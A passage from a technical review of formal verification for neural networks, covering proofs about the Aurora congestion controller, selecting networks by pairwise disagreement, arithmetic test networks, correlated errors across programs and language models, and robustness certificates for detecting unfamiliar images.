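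Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulation of one sender and one link. The bandwidth ranged from 1.2 to 6 megabits per second, the latency from 50 to 500 milliseconds, the buffer from 2 to 2,981 packets and the random loss from 0 to 5%. They then tested it outside these ranges. Aurora used almost all the capacity of links as fast as 128 megabits per second, more than 20 times the training maximum. It did poorly at a latency of 1 millisecond, where processing delays of about the same size distorted its measurements.

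Aurora succeeds on fast links partly because Jay and colleagues gave it ratios instead of absolute speeds and delays, so that different links would produce similar inputs. A link can therefore lie far outside the training range while the 30 numbers that describe it remain similar to those seen in training. To find inputs unlike those in training, an engineer has to change the ratios.

### Earlier proofs about Aurora

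*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) verified Aurora against written rules before anyone used it to test selection by disagreement. One rule requires Aurora to eventually raise its sending rate if delays stay low and steady and packets continue to arrive without loss. Another requires it to eventually lower its rate if it sends at least twice as many packets as are acknowledged.

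"Eventually" describes a sequence of decisions, so a query about a single output cannot express it. The tool whiRL 2.0 uses k-induction. It makes k copies of the network, one for each consecutive step, and requires consecutive histories to share nine of their ten intervals. The verifier then searches for a sequence, starting from any history that fits the stated conditions, in which the controller never takes the required action. If the answer is UNSAT, no run under those conditions can last k steps without that action. The proof for excellent conditions needed k = 2 and took a few seconds, while the one for poor conditions needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Both proofs were for a network with one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs.

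Earlier work had found that Aurora can violate a stricter rule that it should never lower its sending rate when conditions are excellent. For such violations, whiRL 2.0 computed an upper limit on the reduction.

These proofs depend on translating each rule correctly into constraints. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) rechecked four properties of Aurora from the whiRL project, got a different result, and attributed the discrepancy to an incorrectly encoded property. A sound verifier can't detect this kind of error because it checks only the property as encoded.

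In the 2021 work, Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora to similar rewards and asked at which sending ratios each copy might fail to slow down. Some failed only if the highest ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest, while others failed once the ratios passed some absolute level. The copies had learned different rules for unfamiliar conditions, a finding that anticipates the selection method.

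### Turning a small buffer into input bounds

For the selection experiment, Amir and colleagues chose a link with a small buffer and a sender that starts much too fast. The initial sending rate was 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's bandwidth in training, but 2 to 8 times in the unfamiliar setting, as might happen if other traffic suddenly took most of the capacity. The small buffer alone would not be new, since Jay and colleagues' training range already included buffers of two packets.

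A verifier cannot use a description like "small buffer", so someone who understands computer networks has to translate it into a range for each input. A small buffer holds few packets, so the delay stays close to its minimum and hardly changes, and the link drops the excess packets. If a sender transmits at r times the bandwidth and the link has no buffer, one packet in r gets through and the sending ratio is r, so a rate of 8 times the bandwidth gives a ratio of about 8.

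| Statistic, in each of the ten intervals | Range in the queries | Physical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Latency gradient | −0.007 to 0.007 | The queue hardly grows or shrinks |
| Latency ratio | 1 to 1.04 | Packets hardly wait |
| Sending ratio | 0.7 to 8 | From no loss to seven packets in eight lost |

The translation involves some judgement. According to the 2021 paper, the sending ratio is never below 1, but this range starts at 0.7. A value below 1 is possible if an interval includes acknowledgements for packets sent earlier. The simulated tests also used slightly different limits from the queries, with latency gradients from −0.01 to 0.01 and latency ratios from 1 to 1.01. A simulated gradient of 0.009 would therefore fall outside the set the verifier covered.

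The domain is a 30-dimensional box that contains many histories no link would produce, such as a sending ratio that alternates between 0.7 and 8. The verifier searches these too, so two controllers can get a large pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT) because they disagree on a history that neither will encounter.

The second of the 2021 rules applies to much of this domain, since it also covers low delays with heavy losses. But it requires only that the rate fall, and the size of the reduction also matters. If the sending rate starts at 8 times the link's bandwidth, a controller that always outputs −10 brings it down to capacity in ten steps. One that always outputs −2 needs 43 steps, so it loses packets for most of a 50-step episode like those in the main experiment. Both controllers satisfy the rule, but comparing outputs can distinguish them.

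### The selection and its repeats

Amir and colleagues trained more than 100 Aurora controllers and picked 16 with high average rewards over 40,000 episodes under the training conditions. Each had hidden layers of 32 and 16 nodes, like the original, but used ReLUs instead of the original's smooth activation function, which complete verifiers can't handle. In simulations of the unfamiliar setting, 7 of the 16 reached the required average reward of 99.

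Training rewards did not reliably predict which controllers would do well in the unfamiliar setting. Controller 16, for example, did worse than controller 15 in training but was the best of all in the unfamiliar setting.

The verifier ran 24,000 queries, using the plain difference between outputs as the distance and a tolerance of 1. All but 12 finished within 12 hours. Those 12 timed out without returning SAT or UNSAT, so the evidence for their pairs is incomplete. The procedure then removed controllers by disagreement score, as in Cartpole, until only controllers 7, 9 and 16 remained, all of them good.

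Three controllers picked at random from this pool would all be good 6.25% of the time (35 of 560 possible choices). The order of removal is stronger evidence. The first four controllers removed (1, 2, 6 and 13) were the four worst in the simulations, and a random choice of four would match them with a probability of 1 in 1,820. That figure deserves some caution because nobody chose this outcome as the test in advance.

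Amir and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 new controllers trained on episodes of 400 steps instead of 50.

| | 50-step training | 400-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad controllers | 7 and 9 | 11 and 5 |
| Kept by the 25% rule | 7, 9, 16 | 20, 27, 28 |
| Kept by the largest-gap rule | 7, 16 | 20, 22, 27, 28 |
| Kept by the combined rule | 7, 16 | 20, 27, 28 |
| Bad controllers kept | none | none |
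| Chance that three random controllers are all good (own calculation) | 6.25% | 29.5% |
| Average PDT, pairs of discarded good controllers | 20.67 | 9.32 |
| Average PDT, pairs of discarded bad controllers | 26.22 | 25.3 |

The second success is weaker evidence because most of that pool was good. If three were chosen at random each time, the chance that both choices would succeed is about 1.8%.

The PDTs in the last two rows are large. If the outputs set the rate by Jay and colleagues' formula, a difference of 20.67 could mean that one controller keeps its rate while the other divides it by about 1.5. So the good controllers did not agree as closely across the domain as the Karenina hypothesis might suggest. In the first pool, they disagreed only somewhat less than the bad ones did, but this was enough to rank them.

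### One set, many distributions

In a further test, Amir and colleagues kept the same ranges of link conditions but replaced the uniform distribution with two bell-shaped ones. These were centred 30% and 80% of the way up each range and cut off at its ends. The procedure again removed every unsuccessful controller from both pools.

The selection needed no new queries, because a bound that holds for every input in Ψ also holds for the average under any distribution on Ψ. An average measured under one distribution does not bound the average under another. For example, if two controllers agree on 99% of inputs and differ by 10 on the rest, their average difference is 0.1 under uniform sampling but 10 if every input comes from that 1%.

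This argument covers only how much the controllers agree, not how well they perform. A controller that does well under one distribution may do badly under another, even if its PDTs are small, so the new simulations did test the hypothesis. Amir and colleagues also write that all the removed controllers scored low under the new distributions. That is hard to reconcile with the first pool, where the procedure discarded four controllers that were good under the original distribution.

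### Replacing the verifier with gradient search

Finding a PDT means maximising the difference between two outputs over a box of inputs. A gradient search moves the input in the direction in which the difference grows fastest. It runs far faster than a verifier, but it can stop at a local peak, so the largest difference it finds may be smaller than the true maximum.

Amir and colleagues tried three versions. The simplest takes one step from the starting point. The second takes many steps and moves the input back into the box whenever it leaves. The third adds penalties for inputs on which the controllers push in opposite directions, because the distance used for Cartpole and Mountain Car excludes those inputs. Each pool had 120 pairs of controllers.

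| Search and pool | Same PDT as the verifier | Lower PDT | Failed | Only good controllers kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, Aurora (50-step training) | 70 | 50 | 0 | Yes with the 25% and combined rules, no with the largest-gap rule |
| One step, Aurora (400-step training) | 111 | 9 | 0 | Yes with all three rules |
| Many steps, Aurora (50-step training) | 104 | 16 | 0 | Yes with the 25% and combined rules, no with the largest-gap rule |
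| With penalties, Mountain Car | 38 | 35 | 47 | No with all three rules |
| With penalties, Cartpole | 56 | 61 | 3 | No with all three rules |

"Failed" means that the search did not find outputs of both signs, which the distance for these two tasks requires.

Amir and colleagues conclude that verification is crucial to their method. The table supports this for Cartpole and Mountain Car, at least when verification is compared with this particular search, but the case is much weaker for Aurora. Under the 25% rule, the paper's main one, even the one-step search kept only good controllers, although it underestimated 50 of the 120 PDTs in the first pool. Selection requires only a roughly correct ranking, which many individual errors may leave intact.

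The searches were also fairly basic. In the 2023 version, Amir and colleagues mention "multiple gradient-based searches", but they give the middle of the box as the starting point and don't describe random restarts in either version.

The toy networks N₁(x) = ReLU(x) and N₂(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) show why this matters. On the domain [−10, 10] the midpoint is 0, where both networks output 0 and the difference between them is flat. A search that starts there never moves and returns a PDT of 0, although the true value is 4. A search that starts above 2 finds the true value, and a random start has a 40% chance of landing in that region. The chance that ten random starts all miss it is only 0.6%. Restarts are the usual remedy for local peaks, though they may help less in 30 dimensions. Without them, the comparison does not establish that a well-designed search would fail.

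An engineer can combine search with the verifier. Any input that the search finds proves that the PDT is at least as large as the disagreement on that input. The verifier could start from this value and check only for larger disagreements, which would save many of the SAT queries in the binary search. Only the upper limit would still depend on the verifier.

### Random sampling

An even simpler substitute is to draw 1,000 inputs from the domain, run every network on them and record the largest difference for each pair. For a pool of 16 small networks this takes 16,000 evaluations, which a computer can do in well under a minute. Amir and colleagues tried it on all five of their pools, including a pool of networks that add two numbers. The middle columns show which networks the 25% rule kept.

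| Pool | Kept with the verifier | Kept with sampling | Did sampling keep a bad network under any rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 6, 7, 9 | 6, 7, 9 | No |
| Mountain Car | 8, 10, 15 | 1, 5, 8 | Yes |
| Aurora (50-step training) | 7, 9, 16 | 7, 15, 16 | Yes |
| Aurora (400-step training) | 20, 27, 28 | 20, 27, 28 | No |
| Addition | 5, 8, 10 | 6, 8, 10 | No |

Sampling chose the same three networks as the verifier in two pools and a different set, all good, in a third. In the first Aurora pool, the largest-gap rule kept controllers 7, 9, 11 and 16. Controllers 7, 9 and 16 are good, so at least one of 11 and 15, which the 25% rule kept, must be bad. The combined rule still kept only 7 and 16.

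The number of inputs may explain the trouble with Aurora. If each input was sampled uniformly and independently, all ten sending ratios would fall in the upper half of their range in only one sample in 1,024. But a sender that starts at 8 times the bandwidth and slows down gradually would see high ratios for many intervals in a row. A thousand random points would therefore include very few of the conditions that this domain was supposed to represent.

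Mountain Car needs a different explanation, because it has only two inputs and 1,000 points cover its domain densely. The difficulty there comes from the distance function. In over a third of the pairs, no sample produced a negative output. If negative outputs occurred on even 0.3% of the domain, 1,000 uniform samples would miss them only about 5% of the time, so the region where both controllers push in the negative direction is tiny or empty for most of these pairs. The distance is the smaller of two maxima, one of which is taken only over that region, so a tiny part of the domain can determine the whole score. The verifier can find inputs there, but those inputs probably reveal little about how a controller drives.

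### Ensembles with low variance

The last substitute used a common way of estimating uncertainty, which is to run several networks on the same input and measure how much their outputs vary. Amir and colleagues ran all 560 possible groups of three from the 16 Cartpole controllers on 10,000 unfamiliar inputs. They looked for the group with the lowest variance, and it included controller 8, which was bad.

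This result is weak evidence for the verifier, because random sampling without a verifier had picked three good controllers from the same pool. The ensemble test differed from the selection method in two other ways, either of which could account for the failure. It measured typical variation instead of the largest disagreement, and it chose the most similar trio directly instead of removing outliers from the full pool. A few controllers with similar faults can form a close trio even if they disagree with all the others.

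Across these tests, the verifier was the only method that never kept a bad network under any removal rule Amir and colleagues applied. But the tests covered only five pools, and the clearest failures of the alternatives involved the unusual distance used for Cartpole and Mountain Car. An engineer who only wants a good controller could reasonably start with a search that uses many restarts. A verifier is necessary if the engineer also needs a guarantee that two controllers never differ by more than a stated amount.

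### Training a controller towards a certificate

Selection is limited to the controllers that training produces. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) instead puts a verifier inside the training loop. The framework, later renamed Canopy, builds on Orca, a controller that combines TCP CUBIC with a neural network. CUBIC computes a congestion window, which limits how much unacknowledged data may be in transit, and the network multiplies it by 2²ᵃ, where a lies between −1 and 1. The network can thus shrink the window to a quarter of its size or quadruple it.

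Their specification is a set of written rules. The window must not grow if the normalised queueing delay has been between 0.75 and 1 over the recent steps, and must not shrink if the delay has been between 0 and 0.25. A separate rule limits the effect of measurement noise by requiring that an error of up to 5% in the observed state change the window by at most 1%.

At each training step, the verifier takes an interval of possible delays and computes an interval that contains every resulting change to the window. C3 rewards the controller for the fraction of this output interval that satisfies the rule, because a yes-or-no result would nearly always be no early in training and would give the controller little guidance. If the rule allows changes from −10 to 0 and the computed interval is −6 to 2, the fraction is 6/8, or 0.75. The best version weighted this reward at 25% and Orca's usual performance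 reward at 75%.

Yang and colleagues compared C3 with Orca on 22 recorded or constructed patterns of changing bandwidth. For each time step, they divided the range of delays into 50 parts and counted the step as certified only if the verifier proved the rule for all 50.

| Rule | Time steps certified with C3 | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Do not grow the window when delays are long | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times as many |
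| Do not shrink the window when delays are short | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times as many |
| Limit the effect of noise | 44–70% | Orca: under 5% |

The controller trained on the two delay rules also had shorter delays than Orca in practice. Its 95th-percentile delays, which only the slowest 5% of packets exceed, were 7–38% shorter with small buffers and 29–78% shorter with large ones.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not guarantee a controller that satisfies a rule on all inputs, and 29–50% of the time steps remained uncertified for the delay rules. The controller may still satisfy the rules at some of these steps, because loose interval bounds can fail to certify a rule that holds. The certificates also cover less than the Aurora queries, which let all 30 inputs vary at once. In each certificate, only the queueing delay varies, while inputs such as throughput and loss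 keep the values observed at that step of the test run. Each certificate therefore covers only a narrow slice of the input space around a state that the run visited.

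## Arithmetic networks: does agreement mean correctness?

In the control tasks, a simulator could measure how well a controller did over a whole run but not the error of a single output. For their last experiment, Amir and colleagues chose adding two numbers, a task where a formula gives the right output. This allows a closer test of the Karenina hypothesis, and a verifier could also check the networks against the correct answer instead of against each other.

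### Adding two numbers out of ten

Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks to take ten real numbers and output the sum of the first two. The training examples gave only the inputs and the sum, so each network had to learn which two inputs mattered. All 50 networks learned from the same 10,000 examples, with every input drawn uniformly from [−10, 10], and differed only in the random seed. Each had three hidden layers of ten ReLUs. The unfamiliar domain was [−1000, 1000] for all ten inputs.

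Networks trained on arithmetic often do badly outside their training range, even when the task is just to copy a number. Slightly wrong slopes are enough to cause this. Suppose a network gives each of the eight irrelevant inputs a weight of 0.005 instead of 0. Together, these weights can shift the output by at most 0.4 on the training range, which is small for sums between −20 and 20, but by as much as 40 on the wider domain.

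### Selecting from the best and the worst

To build the pool, Amir and colleagues ranked the 50 networks by their largest error on 100,000 random inputs from the wider domain and kept the five best and the five worst. The worst network was off by as much as 210, on a task whose outputs range from −2,000 to 2,000.

The selection procedure removed all five bad networks within three rounds and ended with three good ones, including the best of the 50. If each round removes a quarter of the pool, rounded down, the first three rounds remove two, two and one networks, so the first five removed were exactly the five bad ones. The probability of this under a random removal order is 1 in 252.

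This pool makes the task easier than a natural one would. It leaves out the 40 networks in the middle, which creates a wide gap between good and bad networks that an engineer's own pool might not have. Building the pool also required the right answers, which the method is supposed to do without. Among the good networks, the scores did not follow quality closely. The procedure kept the best, fourth-best and fifth-best networks and discarded the second-best and third-best.

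The verifier was not essential to the selection either. The largest-gap rule kept exactly the five good networks when it used PDTs estimated from 1,000 random inputs, and four of them when it used the verifier's PDTs.

One of the paper's figures shows the surviving networks as 5, 8 and 10, but the text on averaging them names 5, 8 and 9. The appendix numbers the networks in the order of their seeds. By that numbering, network 10 is the fifth-best of the 50 and network 9 is the second-worst, so the 9 is probably a mistake.

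Amir and colleagues also averaged the outputs of the three survivors and measured the errors on 5,000 random inputs from each range.

| | Network 5 | Network 8 | Third network | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error, inputs in [−10, 10] | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Mean error, inputs in [−10, 10] | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Largest error, inputs in [−1000, 1000] | 69.7 | 56.9 | 84.8 | 35.6 |
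| Mean error, inputs in [−1000, 1000] | 9.23 | 5.61 | 6.77 | 5.67 |

The range grew by a factor of 100 and the largest errors grew by factors of about 125 to 230, so slightly wrong slopes would explain most of the growth. On the wider range, the three networks' largest errors had a mean of 70.5, and averaging the networks halved this to 35.6. Averaging would have changed nothing if the three had made the same mistakes on the same inputs, so their errors must differ considerably, as the hypothesis requires of wrong answers.

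### Bounding the error directly

Because the right answer is x₁ + x₂, a verifier could bound each network's error without comparing it to any other. The precondition is that every input lies in [−1000, 1000], and the postcondition is

|N(x) − (x₁ + x₂)| ≥ δ.

UNSAT proves that the network is within δ of the correct sum on the whole domain. Binary search over δ then finds the largest error, which is the PDT between the network and one that adds perfectly. A perfect adder needs only two ReLU neurons, since x₁ + x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

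Searching for the error would probably take less computation than the published experiment. Each search involves one network with 30 ReLUs, and ten searches would cover the pool. The experiment ran 2,295 queries, 51 for each of the 45 pairs, and each query involved two networks with 60 ReLUs in total. All the queries finished, over 96% of them in less than an hour and the slowest in just under 13.8 hours.

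Amir and colleagues instead measured the errors by sampling, which tends to miss the largest ones. If a network's slope is too high by 0.01 for every input, its error is 0.01 times the sum of the inputs, so it reaches 100 in the corner where all ten inputs equal 1,000. Random inputs in ten dimensions rarely come close to a corner. The largest error would typically be about 65 in 5,000 uniform samples and about 74 in 100,000.

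The direct query proves correctness, up to δ, while the PDT query proves only agreement. An engineer who wanted a guarantee for addition would use the direct query and would not need a pool. The pairwise method is meant for tasks without a formula, and addition serves only to test it.

### What agreement implies

Let β₁ and β₂ be the largest errors of two networks on the domain, and let α be their PDT. The distance between the two outputs is never more than the sum of their distances from the right answer, so

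α ≤ β₁ + β₂.

Accurate networks must therefore agree, and proving this requires no hypothesis. As with the controllers, a small PDT lets us infer a second network's accuracy from the first's (β₂ ≤ β₁ + α) only if we already have a bound on the first network's error. Without such a bound, agreement doesn't prove accuracy unless we assume the Karenina hypothesis.

To support the hypothesis, Amir and colleagues compared PDTs among the networks their method had discarded, averaging separately over pairs of good networks and pairs of bad ones. The pair counts in the table were calculated separately from the selection results.

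| Pool | Average PDT, good pairs | Average PDT, bad pairs | Good as a share of bad | Good pairs | Bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 8.44 | 47% | 1 | 55 |
| Mountain Car | 1.39 | 2.08 | 67% | 21 or 36 | 6 |
| Aurora (50-step training) | 20.67 | 26.22 | 79% | 6 | 36 |
| Aurora (400-step training) | 9.32 | 25.3 | 37% | 28 | 10 |
| Addition | 180 | 299 | 60% | 1 | 10 |

Good networks agreed more than bad ones in all five pools. However, two of the five averages for good networks come from a single pair, because the procedure discarded only two good networks in the Cartpole pool and two in the addition pool. The table also leaves out the surviving networks, which agreed most, so it may understate the gap.

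For addition, the smaller PDTs among sufficiently accurate networks are also limited evidence for the hypothesis, because the inequality already guarantees that these networks agree. Under the hypothesis, wrong networks should disagree, and the bad pairs test this. Their average PDT of 299 supports it for these five networks. In the control tasks, "good" refers to rewards rather than distance from a known output, so the inequality doesn't guarantee agreement and both columns are evidence.

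The figure of 180 is the PDT of the second- and third-best networks. By the same inequality, at least one of them must be wrong by 80 or more somewhere in the domain, even allowing for the search tolerance of 20.

### When wrong networks share an error

As in the earlier toy pool of three networks, the procedure can discard a correct network if the wrong ones resemble each other. When the task is addition, the shared error can also be too small to notice in training. Suppose network A adds correctly, but B and C have both learned to depend slightly on the third input, which they should ignore.

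| Network | Largest error on [−10, 10] | Largest error on [−1000, 1000] | Disagreement score on [−1000, 1000] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| B: x₁ + x₂ + 0.05x₃ | 0.5 | 50 | 30 |
| C: x₁ + x₂ + 0.06x₃ | 0.6 | 60 | 35 |

On the wider domain, the PDT is 50 for A and B, 60 for A and C, and 10 for B and C. A has the highest score, so the procedure removes the only correct network. The remaining networks, B and C, agree to within 10 but have maximum errors of 50 and 60, and averaging their outputs still leaves a maximum error of 55. Each PDT is exact, so a better verifier would not change the outcome, but querying the error directly would reject both B and C.

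Adding a second correct network reverses the result, and the procedure then removes C first and B next. The procedure tends to keep the largest group of similar networks, so it works when the correct networks form that group. Whether they do depends on how often separately trained networks make the same mistake, which has to be measured experimentally.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Some evidence comes from classifiers. In *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, Jiang and Baek (2022) describe training a network twice with different seeds and counting how often the two copies disagree on unlabelled test data. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training algorithm.) This disagreement rate could be anywhere from zero, if the copies always make the same errors, to twice the average error rate. It was close to the error rate itself for several architectures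 and image data sets.

They explain this by calibration. In a task with two classes, consider all the inputs on which a fraction q of the trained copies choose the first class. Two copies picked at random disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). The copies are calibrated if the first class is correct for a fraction q of these inputs. The probability that a random copy chooses the first class while the second is correct is then q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely, so the copy is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), the same as the probability of disagreement. For q = 0.9, both probabilities are 18%.

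Calibration rules out the failure in the example above. If every copy chooses the first class for some inputs, q is 1, and calibration requires the first class to be correct for all of them. An error that all the copies share violates calibration but does not raise the disagreement rate. Jiang and Baek note that ensembles are well calibrated on the training distribution, but nothing guarantees this elsewhere. When they trained networks on one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on others, such as sketches, disagreement matched error for many pairs of styles but not all.

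*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* reports that earlier estimates of error under shift were accurate on average but far too low for a sizeable fraction of shifts. The paper instead derives an upper bound on the error by training one classifier to disagree with another, rather than relying on whatever disagreement two random seeds produce. The bound depends on a condition that held practically every time in the paper's experiments. The method resembles a verifier's search for the worst case, but over classifiers instead of inputs. It needs unlabelled examples from the new conditions, which an engineer who knows only the range of each input does not have. It also bounds only the average error, so rare large errors can remain.

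### Programs and models that fail together

Software engineers faced the same question decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing these programs without known answers by treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. Both ideas assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

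*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a strict form of this assumption, that the versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

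But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. Some of the shared causes were mistakes that seem natural in hindsight. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when numbers are rounded. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

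Knight and Leveson reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, even though the versions' failures were correlated. The selection method can also tolerate some shared errors, as long as they do not outnumber the right answers. A safety argument that multiplies failure probabilities cannot tolerate them, because it assumes that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

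In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. The main cause was a shared geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, even though a smaller circle can contain them when they form an obtuse triangle.

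Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

In studies, large language models also often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while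 the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so majority voting missed correct answers that some models had given.

Models' errors also coincide when the output is a number. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unknown quantities, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Multiple-choice questions might exaggerate the effect because they can have one especially plausible wrong answer.

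None of these rates carries over directly to small ReLU networks, whose mistakes may have different causes. But the networks in a selection pool have more in common than these language models do, since they share an architecture and a training set and differ only in their seeds. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture agree more on wrong answers. An engineer could make shared errors less likely by varying the architecture and training data across the pool, but variety alone may not be enough. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

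## Robustness certificates and guaranteed low confidence on unfamiliar images

Image classifiers are harder to verify because a range of values for each pixel doesn't describe the set of photographs. Almost every image within those ranges is noise. Some photographs also show objects for which the classifier has no label. An ordinary robustness certificate proves that the classifier's label stays the same throughout a small ball around one image. Another kind of certificate proves that the classifier has low confidence in every label throughout such a ball, which is the right behaviour for an unknown object.

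### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only changes of up to its radius in each pixel, and fog changes pixels by much more than the usual radii. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.01, and fog replaces 30% of each pixel's value with a light grey of 0.8. A dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, a change of 0.21, or 21 times the radius. The certificate for the clear image therefore gives no information about the foggy one.

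A verifier can compute a new certificate around the foggy image, but this only proves that nearby images get the same label, not that the label is correct. Similarly, if a classifier with no class for deer labels a deer as a car, a certificate shows that slightly altered pictures of the deer are also labelled "car".

Certificates could still be a useful statistical signal if misclassified or unfamiliar images tend to have smaller certified radii. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) tested this for both kinds of image.

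### The certified radius as a sign of error

For the first test, Franco and colleagues trained four small networks, with 210 to 4,852 neurons, on ten classes of German traffic signs. They ran GPUPoly, a sound but incomplete verifier, on 4,800 test images at 400 radii. The verifier checked whether the predicted label was stable without using the true label, which would not be available in operation.

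Requiring a certificate at a small radius removed about 75% of the wrong answers but only about 11% of the right ones. In a typical case, correctly classified images fell from about 90% of the test set to 80%, and misclassified ones from about 8% to 2%. The error rate among accepted images fell from about 8% to 2.4%, but the system would have to refer nearly a fifth of all images to a person.

The useful radii were tiny. For a convolutional network with ordinary training, the verifier certified about 75% of the test images with the right label and 1% with a wrong one at a radius of about 0.003. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius is less than one brightness step in a standard 8-bit image, so the ball contains no other image that such a file could store. The certificate therefore guarantees almost nothing about other images, but it is useful for what it indicates about the original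 one.

Franco and colleagues then altered the test images. The table shows how well the certified radius separated right from wrong answers, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a random correctly classified image has a larger certified radius than a random misclassified one, so at 50% the radius separates them no better than chance.

| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | AUC, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | AUC, adversarial training |
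|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blurred | 91.7% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 63.8% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Scaled by a factor of 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 50.9% | 38.6% | 54.4% |

Both columns show results for convolutional networks. Adversarial training means training on images altered to cause errors. The certified radius became a weaker signal of misclassification as accuracy fell, which is when a warning is most needed. On the scaled signs, both networks misclassified more than 60% of the images, and the radius was hardly better than chance at identifying which ones.

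Later work supports the link between stability and correctness on more familiar images. *RAT* (2025) used the robust radius to detect misclassified inputs and found that the radius lost less of its accuracy than other scores did when the classifier was very confident. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), certified images were correct 98.9% of the time, against 82.6%. That certificate is a calibrated statistical limit on how often an image is both certified and changes label under perturbation. It does not prove that the label stays the same for every image in a ball around the input.

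### Why unfamiliar images can have large certificates

Certificates become easier to obtain far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each one. If an input moves outward along a straight line, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the logits, the network's raw scores for each class, usually grow at different rates, so the gap between the highest logit and the others widens.

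For example, suppose one class has the logit 2x and another has the logit x + 10. The first class has the higher logit whenever x is above 10. At x = 12, the label stays the same for any change in x smaller than 2, and at x = 1,000 for any change smaller than 990. The softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities, also gives the first class higher confidence as x grows, from 88% at x = 12 to practically 100% at x = 1,000.

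Franco and colleagues proved a general version of this for almost every direction, provided the ball fits inside the final linear region. They acknowledge that ordinary images can't reach such distances because their pixel values are bounded. The theorem shows that a large certificate isn't general evidence of familiarity, but it doesn't predict what will happen with real photographs.

They tested real photographs separately. For each network, they compared the certified radius with standard OOD scores, including the classifier's own confidence and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Here, the AUC is the chance that a familiar image gets a more "familiar" score than an unfamiliar one. They ran the verifier on only the first 1,000 images of each test set because that many took about 20 minutes per radius on the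 largest network.

| Familiar images and training | Unfamiliar images | Certified radius | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | Japanese characters | 87.1% | 85.5% | 92.0% |
| Digits, ordinary | Clothing | 78.3% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | House numbers | 70.3% | 83.7% | 89.0% |
| Traffic signs, outlier exposure | House numbers | 34.2% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
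| Traffic signs, outlier exposure | Photographs of animals and vehicles | 18.9% | 97.9% | 97.8% |

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes on images from a large unrelated collection. This made confidence an excellent detector of unfamiliar images, but in the last row the unfamiliar image had the larger certified radius in about four-fifths of pairs.

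Franco and colleagues take this as support for their theorem. A more direct explanation is that a robustness certificate covers only which class ranks first. Suppose a network gives one of ten classes 10.9% and the others 9.9% each throughout a ball. The certificate is valid because the label never changes, even though the network is almost completely unsure. For unknown objects, certifying the confidence itself is more useful.

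### GOOD: proving that confidence stays low

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) introduce GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection) in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. A tiny change to an unfamiliar image can make a classifier confident, so they require low confidence on the image and everywhere in a ball around it.

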